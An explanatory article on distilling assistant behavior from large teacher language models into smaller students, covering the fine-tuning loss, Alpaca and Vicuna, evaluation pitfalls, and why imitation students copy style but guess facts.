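# Distilling aligned behavior from large teacher models into smaller students

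## How a small model is trained on a large model's answers

Distillation trains one machine-learning model on the output of another, usually to give a small, cheap model some of the abilities or habits of a large, expensive one. The model that supplies the output is called the teacher, and the model trained on it is called the student. With language models, the output can be plain text. Developers send prompts to the teacher, collect its answers and train the student to write similar ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes AI labs routinely distilling their own models into smaller versions for customers. Outsiders can do the same with any assistant that answers them over the internet, whether or not its owner agrees.

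### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by picking a token, appending it and repeating the process. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since web pages contain both. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

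OpenAI trained its assistant models in two stages, and much later work follows the same outline. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and training made the model more likely to produce them. In preference training, contractors ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, a second model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning pushed the assistant towards answers that this second model scored highly. The SFT data covered only about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000. Even so, the contractors preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) to those of the 175-billion-parameter base model GPT-3, so by their judgment, good assistant behavior did not require a large model.

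In distillation, a teacher model does the contractors' work. The teacher, which has already been through both stages, writes the example answers, ranks other models' answers, or does both, as in *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). This costs much less. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) paid less than $500 for 52,000 teacher-written examples.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. For a distilled student, aligned behavior means following instructions, keeping to the tone of an assistant, acknowledging the limits of its knowledge and abilities, and declining harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. These behaviors are visible in the student's answers, and they are a narrower goal than alignment with human values. Ouyang and colleagues said their own procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of a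 particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers. A student learns such preferences indirectly, from its teacher's answers.

### One training example

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the teacher answers "Canberra." The training program first puts the prompt in a fixed template that marks where the instruction ends and the answer begins. In *Simple solution to training causal LMs with seq2seq objective*, larrylawl (2023) suspects that the Alpaca template served this purpose, because a model might not otherwise distinguish the two. The program then joins the prompt and answer into one sequence, splits it into tokens and runs the student on the whole sequence. At each position, the student produces probabilities for the next token.

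The prompt positions do not count. The program gives them a special label, commonly the number −100, which removes them from the calculation; Raschka notes that the filler tokens used to bring examples to equal length should always get this label too. What remains is the answer. Suppose it consists of three tokens ("Canberra", the full stop and an invisible end marker) and that the untrained student gives them probabilities of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.50. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms:

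$$-\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.80 - \ln 0.50 = 1.204 + 0.223 + 0.693 = 2.120$$

Training adjusts the student's parameters slightly to lower this number, which tends to raise all three probabilities. The student learns when to stop by learning to predict the end marker. It predicts the full stop after reading the teacher's "Canberra", even if it would have written something else there.

Over a dataset of $N$ prompts $x_i$ with teacher answers $y_i$, the SFT loss is

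$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_S\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before it, and $M$ is the number of answer tokens in the whole dataset.

Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to give prompt tokens a weight of 0.01 by default, according to *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024). *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) tested many different weights for prompt and answer on five small models and three datasets. The conventional choice (0 for the prompt, 1 for the answer) did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the best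 weights beat it by about 6.5 percent in relative terms. That gain is probably overstated, since it compares one fixed setting with the best of dozens on the same tests. The convention is still a reasonable default, but small differences between two students may come from the weighting rather than the teacher.

### What the loss minimizes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on many teacher answers pulls the student towards the teacher's whole range of answers, even though it looks like rote copying. A few lines of algebra make this precise.

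For a prompt $x$, the teacher gives every possible answer $y$ some probability $p_T(y\mid x)$, and the student gives it $p_S(y\mid x)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two such distributions are. It equals zero only when they coincide, and it depends on which of the two comes first. The forward version, from teacher to student, averages over the teacher's answers:

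$$\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_S(y\mid x)}$$

Splitting the logarithm of the fraction into two parts and rearranging gives

$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\log p_S(y\mid x)}_{\text{expected SFT loss}} \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\;+\;\underbrace{H(p_T)}_{\text{teacher's entropy}}$$

with $H(p_T)=-\sum_y p_T(y\mid x)\log p_T(y\mid x)$. The left side is the average of $-\log p_S(y\mid x)$ over answers drawn from the teacher. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so this is the same summed token loss as in the Canberra example. The entropy measures how varied the teacher's answers are. Nothing in the student can change it, so any reduction in the expected loss is an equal reduction in the divergence. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, go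 through the same derivation, and Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, show that it also holds token by token along the teacher's text.

Suppose the teacher writes "Canberra." nine times in ten and "It is Canberra." the rest of the time. The entropy of its answers is 0.325, so even a perfect copy of the teacher would have an expected loss of 0.325. A student that gives each wording a probability of one half has an expected loss of 0.693. The extra 0.368 is the student's divergence from the teacher, which training can remove.

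*Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced sequence-level distillation, which trains a student on a teacher's whole outputs, in this case translations. The older method, probability matching, trains the student on the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities at every position, so the teacher's text alone is not enough.

The identity holds for an average over all possible answers, which is impossible to compute, so developers train on samples. How they choose the samples changes what the student converges to. Kim and Rush used a search procedure to find roughly the most probable translation of each sentence and trained on that alone, although it had on average only 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability in German to English. This worked well for translation, but it trains the student to reproduce the teacher's most probable wording, not the range of its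 answers. Most recent work draws answers at random, often at a lowered temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or with a filter that discards bad answers. In those cases the student approaches the sharpened or filtered distribution instead of the teacher's original one.

Yan and colleagues measured the effect of sampling temperature on mathematics problems, using 50,000 answers from a 120-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Training on answers sampled at temperature 1.0 gave the student a higher training loss than training on answers sampled at 0.6, but the student scored 1.4 and 4.2 points higher on two sets of competition problems. They interpret the higher loss as a sign that learning was harder. Part of the increase must come from entropy, because more varied answers raise the lowest loss that any student can reach. Training loss is therefore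 a poor way to compare students trained on different datasets.

Dividing by a single $M$ for the whole dataset only rescales the loss, but many training programs average within each answer or batch instead. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) points out that these averages weight answers by length and no longer exactly equal the sequence-level divergence.

The direction of the divergence matters more for a small student. Forward KL heavily penalizes the student for giving low probability to any answer the teacher might well write. A student that lacks the capacity to reproduce all of these answers then spreads its probability too thinly, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, and some of that probability can land on answers the teacher would almost never give.

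### What the text leaves out

The most direct loss is the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher in the example gave "Canberra" 0.93, "Sydney" 0.05 and "carrot" almost nothing, the student still receives only one word. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a model has learned is in the relative probabilities of its wrong answers. For example, an image classifier may rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it makes that mistake far more often than it mistakes the car for a carrot. In their experiment with handwritten digits, a small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test set. The same network made 74 when trained to match a large network's probabilities, close to the large network's 67. When they removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s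 in the test set, after they corrected a single value for that digit.

When a student trains on the teacher's text alone, its target at each position is only the token the teacher wrote. Sampling the same prompt many times would recover some of the teacher's probability distribution, but would require many more queries. The missing probabilities are a problem for teaching honesty about limits, because an answer the teacher gave with 55 percent probability can look just like one it gave with 99 percent.

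Developers often have to train the student on the teacher's answers because they cannot use its token probabilities. A post in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that token probabilities are not supported with reasoning models. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) notes that the strongest teachers for web tasks usually do not share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with the student, so the two models' probabilities would not match up token by token even if the teacher's were available.

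The teacher's training data is hidden as well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) list it among the things a commercial interface conceals, along with the probabilities and the model's architecture. The student receives the answer "Canberra" but none of the documents from which the teacher learned it. If the base model has already learned the fact, the example mostly teaches it how to present that fact. If not, the example rewards a confident answer with no knowledge behind it, and Gudibande and colleagues warn that this may train a model to guess.

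The student also does not see the teacher's reasons. Many current assistants work through a problem in a long hidden text before they answer, and Anthropic states in its developer documentation that its interface shows at most a summary of this text. This gap is clearest in refusals. "I can't help with that" does not reveal which feature of the request led to the refusal or what change would get an answer, so the student has to learn the boundary between requests the teacher answers and requests it refuses from examples of both.

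*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* distinguishes the teacher's decisions from its phrasing and tone, and points out that a small student trained on the teacher's text has to learn both at once. This is partly useful when the goal is to teach the student an assistant's tone.

A last gap is that the student is trained only to continue the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own, including any mistakes. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from robot learning that small imitation errors can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives an idea of the usual effect. They distilled teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters into a student of 0.6 billion on mathematics, and supervising the student on its own text instead of the teacher's raised accuracy by an average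 of 1.8 points. The gain was 3.55 points when training sequences were long, at up to 4,096 tokens. The problem is probably smaller for short chat answers.

### The tests

Four tests recur in research on distilled assistants. Two have fixed correct answers, and the other two rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' answers.

| Test | Task | Scoring | What it measures |
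|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Share correct; guessing gives about 25 percent | Academic knowledge and some reasoning |
| Natural Questions | Short factual questions on subjects covered by Wikipedia | Share of answers that match a reference answer exactly | Recall of facts |
| MT-Bench | 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight areas from writing to coding | An LLM judge rates each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10; the score is the mean | Quality of conversation over two turns |
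| AlpacaEval | 805 single prompts, mostly requests for help | An LLM judge compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model; the score is a win rate | Helpfulness as the judge sees it |

A typical question in the style of Natural Questions is "What is the name of the bird in *The Lion King*?", with "Zazu" as the reference answer. Under exact matching, a chatty sentence containing the right name can be marked wrong, so a model's style may affect its score even on a test of facts.

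A win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge, human or machine, prefers one model's answer to another's. Fifty percent means the judge has no overall preference. With five of its developers as judges, Alpaca won 90 comparisons against its teacher and lost 89, a win rate of 50.3 percent. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the opponent. Early AlpacaEval results used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the opponent. In figures that Tunstall and colleagues collected in 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2 and GPT-4 all scored between 89 and 96 percent against it. This baseline is so weak that the test hardly separates good assistants from one another.

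Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. Tunstall and colleagues used GPT-4 for both conversation tests, while Chatterjee and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for AlpacaEval and Llama-3.3-70B for MT-Bench, so the two papers' scores are not comparable even on tests with the same name. LLM judges also have biases, some of which favor distilled students.

None of the four tests measures refusals. Tunstall and colleagues reported leading scores for their 7-billion-parameter student but said they had not considered whether it produces harmful outputs.

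## Alpaca and Vicuna, the first low-cost assistants trained this way

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models small enough for a university group to fine-tune. Within five weeks, two academic teams turned LLaMA models into assistants for a combined cost of less than $1,000. Stanford researchers announced Alpaca on March 13, having trained it on tasks generated by its teacher model. Vicuna followed on March 30 and was trained on conversations people had held with ChatGPT.

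### The Alpaca recipe

Alpaca's developers got their training data by adapting the method in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues wrote 175 seed tasks by hand, each with an instruction and a worked example. They showed the base model GPT-3 eight instructions at a time and had it write more. GPT-3 then sorted the new instructions into classification tasks and others, and wrote examples for each. A filter dropped any instruction that overlapped too much with an existing one. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 itself on the resulting 52,000 instructions.

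One of the developers checked 200 examples from the data and found that only 58 percent of the answers were correct and acceptable. In a side experiment, Wang, Kordi and colleagues had a better model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, rewrite all the answers, and the model they trained on the new answers did 10 percent better in human ratings. That experiment was already distillation, and Alpaca used the same teacher to generate both the instructions and the answers.

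Stanford's Alpaca repository lists five changes to Self-Instruct:

- text-davinci-003 replaced the base model GPT-3 as the source of the data.
- A new prompt spelled out what a good task looks like.
- Each request asked for a batch of 20 tasks, which cut the cost sharply.
- The separate handling of classification tasks went.
- Each instruction got one example, where Self-Instruct had often made several.

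The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the prompt in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023). It requests 20 varied tasks in English, with instructions of one or two sentences and answers under 100 words. The teacher must avoid repeating verbs and leave out anything a text model cannot do, such as waking the user at 5pm. The program filled in the first three tasks from the seed set, for example explaining the idiom "black sheep", writing a haiku about summer and recommending a film. The teacher then continued the list, writing each instruction, any input text and the answer in one pass.

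This produced 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500, or about a cent each. Around 40 percent included an input, such as an article to summarize. The developers then ran SFT on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, going through the data three times in batches of 128, for a total of only about 1,200 parameter updates. Training took three hours on eight A100 processors and cost less than $100, which brought the total cost to under $600.

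Alpaca's price covers only the last step. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which announced the second assistant, Meta had used 82,000 processor-hours to train LLaMA 7B, compared with 24 to turn it into Alpaca. The price also excludes what OpenAI paid to build the teacher.

### How close Alpaca came to its teacher

The near-tie with text-davinci-003, 90 wins to 89, came from a test in which the developers did not know which model had written each answer. They took their prompts from 252 test instructions that the Self-Instruct team had written on everyday matters such as email and social media. With so few comparisons, the win rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so the test could have missed a modest advantage for the teacher. The tasks were also fairly easy, and LMSYS objected that the best chatbots could answer them so well that people struggled to tell the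 models apart.

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) later reported a much worse result in *How Far Can Camels Go?* They trained LLaMA 7B on the Alpaca data and had GPT-4 compare it with text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval, whose prompts include the 252 from the first test. The student won only 21.4 percent of the time. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, and Alpaca's are short, so the true gap is probably smaller, but the result still suggests that the student had not caught up with its teacher.

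Taori and colleagues reported that Alpaca made up facts, seemingly more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, but the capital has been Dodoma since 1974. It also produced toxic text and stereotypes, and could write fluent misinformation on request. They limited its use to academic research, partly because they had not trained it to be safe and partly because of the license terms of LLaMA and OpenAI. They later took the public demo offline, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

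### Vicuna and its conversations

Vicuna's developers, a group of students and faculty from several universities working as LMSYS, did not have to pay for a teacher model's outputs because they collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *The Shifted and The Overlooked* that the site was built on a browser extension that let users choose to upload a chat. LMSYS converted the web pages back to plain formatted text, removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations, and split long ones into pieces short enough for the model.

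LMSYS adapted Vicuna's training code from Alpaca's, with two main changes. It raised the maximum length of an example from 512 tokens to 2,048. It also adapted the loss to conversations with several turns, while Alpaca's examples had all ended after one answer. If a user asks three questions in a row, the program joins the exchange into one sequence and computes the loss on all three of the assistant's answers. The student learns to predict each answer from everything said before it, so it can learn to handle a follow-up such as "give me more ideas like the second one".

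Training the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna took a day on eight A100 processors. It cost about $300 because LMSYS rented spare cloud machines that the provider could take back at any moment. The 7-billion-parameter version cost about $140.

The extra turns may have mattered less than one would expect. In the follow-up paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained one 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on full conversations and another on only the first question and answer of each. The two scored 6.00 and 6.04 out of 10, respectively, on MT-Bench, although half of that test's questions are follow-ups. Perhaps one follow-up per conversation is too few to show a difference.

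### Where the 90 percent came from

The title of the announcement credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT quality". To get this number, LMSYS had GPT-4 write 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). They collected answers from Vicuna, ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Alpaca and the untuned LLaMA. For each question, they then put Vicuna's answer and one rival's into a single prompt and asked GPT-4 to score both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Adding up the 80 scores gave these totals:

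| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Lower total as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 693.0 | 638.0 | 92 percent |
| Bard | 664.0 | 655.5 | 99 percent |
| Alpaca 13B | 583.0 | 704.0 | 83 percent |
| LLaMA 13B, untuned | 513.0 | 694.0 | 74 percent |

So the claim rests on dividing Vicuna's total score, 638, by ChatGPT's, 693. This ratio is a poor measure of how much of ChatGPT's ability Vicuna had. By the same calculation, LLaMA without fine-tuning had 74 percent of Vicuna's quality, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90 percent of the questions. The scale compresses large differences, partly because even a useless answer gets at least one point. Vicuna's total also varied by 66 points depending on which model it was compared with, more than the 55 points that separated it from ChatGPT.

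Vicuna's results look weaker when counted by question instead of by points. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45 percent of the questions and worse on the other 55 percent.

The asterisk in the title led to a note calling the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and asking for more rigorous work. LMSYS explained that language models are prone to make things up, that GPT-4 was not very good at judging answers on coding and mathematics, and that nobody yet had a sound way to evaluate chatbots. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge the answers to the 80 questions twice, swapping their order. Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 51.3 percent of the questions when its answer came first and on 23.8 percent when it came second. Against Alpaca, Vicuna won 92.5 percent in either position. GPT-4 could therefore distinguish a good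 imitation from a weak one, but its judgment of the closer comparison with ChatGPT, on which the headline was based, depended heavily on the order of the answers.

### Invented tasks and real conversations

Zheng and colleagues measured both datasets, but used a larger ShareGPT collection of 125,000 conversations. The Alpaca data contains 4.4 million tokens, with an average answer of 65 tokens. The ShareGPT data contains 370 million tokens, with an average answer of 373 tokens and about three turns per example.

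The questions also differ. Alpaca's teacher wrote short, self-contained exercises, as the prompt required, while people on ShareGPT wanted help with their own affairs. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort 94,000 pieces of these conversations and found that 21.3 percent of requests were for writing and 19.9 percent for coding, with smaller shares for advice, planning and design. One user wanted a route from London to Nice in an electric car, with charging stops, no more than five hours of driving a day and a return to Calais on the 15th or 16th of the month for the Eurotunnel. A teacher that has to invent 20 tasks of two sentences each is unlikely to produce such a detailed request.

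Comparing what a student learns from each source requires using the same student, so Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on each. They also tested a third dataset, in which GPT-4 answered Alpaca's tasks, with answers averaging 162 tokens.

| Test | Untuned LLaMA 13B | Alpaca data | Alpaca tasks, GPT-4 answers | ShareGPT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 49.3 |
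| Grade-school mathematics | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 27.0 |
| Coding | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 34.1 |
| Reading questions in 11 languages | 43.2 | 31.1 | 23.5 | 30.5 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 23.6 | 39.8 | 56.7 | 60.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate against text-davinci-003 | not tested | 21.9 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

The ShareGPT student did far better than the Alpaca student in open-ended conversation, but ShareGPT's real user questions explain only a small part of the gap. When GPT-4, a stronger teacher, wrote longer answers to Alpaca's invented tasks, the student's win rate rose from 21.9 to 63.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the ShareGPT student. The change of teacher also reduced toxic language. When prompted to produce it, the Alpaca student did so 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the student trained on GPT-4's answers and 2.5 percent for the ShareGPT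 student.

In mathematics, by contrast, Alpaca's data made the student worse than the untuned model. GPT-4's answers to the same tasks helped only a little, while ShareGPT nearly doubled the score. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that training on data with few step-by-step solutions makes a model lose the ability to write them. Alpaca's 100-word limit left little room for such steps. ShareGPT may also have done better partly because they used about three times as many examples from it.

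All three datasets made the student worse in other languages, probably because they contained little besides English. Alpaca's prompt required English, but the shared conversations were mostly in English because of which ones were collected. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, have since gathered 142,808 publicly shared conversations with five assistants, in 95 languages.

Zheng and colleagues picked 3,000 varied ShareGPT conversations, all with answers from GPT-4, and trained LLaMA 7B on them. The set had about as many tokens as Alpaca's training data.

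| Training data for LLaMA 7B | Tokens | MT-Bench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| Alpaca | 4.4 million | 4.54 | 40.1 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| All ShareGPT conversations | 370 million | 6.00 | 47.1 |

Training on the full collection, which had 77 times as much data as the selected conversations, raised the student's MT-Bench score by only 0.05 points but its MMLU score by almost ten. The student thus learned a pleasing conversational manner from very little data, while its knowledge score rose much more slowly. Part of the small set's success may come from its teacher, GPT-4, since the full collection also included answers from weaker models.

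Neither source closed the gap in harder skills. Zheng and colleagues compared six models on MT-Bench's questions and calculated each model's average win rate against the others. In the humanities, Vicuna 13B's win rate was 47.5 percent, fairly close to the 53.8 percent of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. In mathematics, the figures were 18.0 and 63.8 percent. On MMLU, Vicuna 13B scored 52.1 and GPT-3.5 scored 70.0.

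### Claims of near parity

In the spring of 2023, many readers took the headline figures at face value, and similar results followed. In April, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) at Berkeley presented Koala, another LLaMA-based assistant, trained on dialogue gathered from the web. They reported that participants in their study rated it at least equal to ChatGPT in more than half of the cases.

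The same month, a Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) identified as Luke Sernau, argued in an internal memo that the company was losing its lead to open models. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on May 4 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it. The memo described the best of the cheaply fine-tuned models as "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", in a passage that Finxter (2023) reprinted.

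Later in May, *QLoRA* (2023) introduced Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter assistant that reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score on Vicuna's 80 questions. Guanaco learned from answers written by people, so it was not distilled, but its result made Vicuna's 92 percent look less like a fluke. The paper also warned that the 80 questions favored open models and that a larger set favored ChatGPT. By then two of Koala's developers, Arnav Gudibande and Eric Wallace, were testing whether distilled students had actually matched their teachers.

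## What imitation models learn from their teachers

In May 2023, Gudibande and colleagues published a study of imitation models, which are students trained on the outputs of a proprietary assistant to behave like it. The teacher was ChatGPT. They varied the training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and used three base models: GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. Human raters thought highly of the students, but on tests with fixed answers the students did no better than their base models and sometimes did worse.

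### Broad and targeted imitation

Most of the students learned from a broad mixture of ChatGPT's answers, made up of about 50,000 English conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public collection that compares ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat service Discord. For comparison, Gudibande and colleagues also tried to copy a single skill, answering short factual questions like those in Natural Questions. They took ten question-and-answer pairs from that test's validation set, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones. ChatGPT produced 6,000 new pairs, with answers only a few words long.

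For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared a student's answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The prompts excluded coding because crowd workers could not check it reliably. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided. They judged about 70 percent of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's judgments on the same prompts showed the same trends.

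Adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, while a larger base model kept improving them. The contrast was sharper on MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval (a set of short programming problems), where more imitation data left scores flat or lowered them and a larger base model steadily raised them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the best way to improve open models was to build better base models. They thought that matching ChatGPT in all areas by imitation would require a dataset much closer in size to the pretraining data, which was roughly a thousand times larger than their imitation dataset.

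Training on ShareGPT conversations raised MMLU scores for Wang, Ivison and colleagues and for Zheng and colleagues, so the claim that broad imitation improves no benchmark is too strong. But a model can get better at a multiple-choice test without learning new facts. The evidence against improvement is stronger for recall, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

### Style and facts in numbers

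To measure style, Gudibande and colleagues compared each student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. Because ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough ceiling for any imitator. The table adds the share of the gap to this ceiling that training closed. For lists, the student's score rose from 13 to 81 percent against a ceiling of 83, so training closed 68 of 70 points, or 97 percent.

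| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | Student | ChatGPT | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Writes a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Correlation of answer length with ChatGPT's | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, 13B, broad data | 20 | 15 | 31 | −45% |
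| Natural Questions, 13B, targeted data | 20 | 27 | 31 | 64% |
| Natural Questions, 7B, broad data | 17 | 10 | 31 | −50% |
| Natural Questions, 7B, targeted data | 17 | 22 | 31 | 36% |

The student learned tone first. After 20 million tokens it sounded as authoritative as ChatGPT, but its use of lists was only about halfway to matching ChatGPT's. The students' output also became less toxic with more data.

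One prompt asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. ChatGPT and the best student both opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct, but the student's was wrong throughout. For example, it described REINFORCE as using a separate critic for each action, when the standard method has no critic. A crowd worker unfamiliar with the subject would have had little reason to prefer one answer to the other.

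The Natural Questions scores are harder to interpret, because exact matching penalizes chatty answers. Gudibande and colleagues describe the test as 3-shot in their text, meaning that each prompt included three solved examples, but as zero-shot in the caption to the results. If it was zero-shot, the prompts had no examples to show that a bare name is enough, and only the targeted student had learned that format. Format could then explain some of the fall from 20 to 15 and some of the rise to 27.

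In either case, 6,000 invented pairs can hardly have contained the answers to most of the test questions, so the targeted student must have improved mainly by making better use of the knowledge already in LLaMA. This fits Gudibande and colleagues' view that fine-tuning mostly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has.

One explanation for the falling scores is a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests. A later experiment in *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* supports this. A student trained on a mix of examples marked "mode A" and "mode B" lost capability only when its prompt named mode B, where it had picked up habits that matched the fine-tuning text. It still performed as well as before in mode A, so it had not lost the underlying skills.

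### Why a student copies the format and guesses the fact

Consider a student that has never read anything about two villages, Arnby and Corvale, and cannot tell them apart. Asked about Arnby, the teacher writes "The village was founded in 1872." Asked about Corvale, it writes the same sentence with 1911. Every token except the year is the same in both answers, so the student can learn to predict those tokens with certainty, at no loss. For the year, it has to make the same prediction in both cases. If it gives 1872 a probability of $q$ and 1911 the rest, its average loss is

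$$L(q) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln q - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The best student therefore writes an otherwise perfect sentence but gets the year right only half the time. With a hundred such villages, all founded in different years, the lowest possible loss would be $\ln 100 = 4.6$ nats, and the student would be right once in a hundred times while sounding just as confident.

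Answering "I don't know" would only increase the student's loss. The teacher gives the correct date for both villages and never writes "I don't know", so a student that gave that answer a probability of 0.1 would add $-\ln 0.9 = 0.105$ nats to its loss. The 0.693 nats are all divergence from the teacher, because the teacher always gives the same year for the same village. The student could remove this loss only by learning to tell the villages apart.

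Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, made the argument in general form, with human experts as the demonstrators. Let $h$ stand for information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. The model can at best match the average of the demonstrator's behavior over everything $h$ might be:

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Sampling from this average amounts to guessing a value for $h$ and then acting as if it had been observed. Gao points out that nothing in the output marks the guess as a guess. Conversely, a model with more knowledge than its demonstrator will learn to request information it does not need. A teacher much larger than its student will usually cause the student to guess, which is why Gudibande and colleagues suggested that it may be better not to imitate a stronger model where doing so would introduce new knowledge.

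In the village example, the student cannot distinguish the questions, but a real student is given two different names and could memorize both dates if it trained on them enough times. Experiments are needed to find out what happens then.

### Tests of the guessing argument

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family. They repeatedly asked the model short factual questions, such as where a place is located, using different example prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

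The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it did so. A simple linear formula described the pattern well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact did about as much harm as learning a known one did good.

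Training on unknown facts did most of its harm late. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts had made almost no difference. After 50 passes, a model trained only on unknown facts could answer 55.8 percent of the questions it had originally known best, down from 95.6 percent at the earlier stopping point. Alpaca's developers made three passes through their data and Gudibande and colleagues made one, so imitation models of that kind probably suffered little of this damage.

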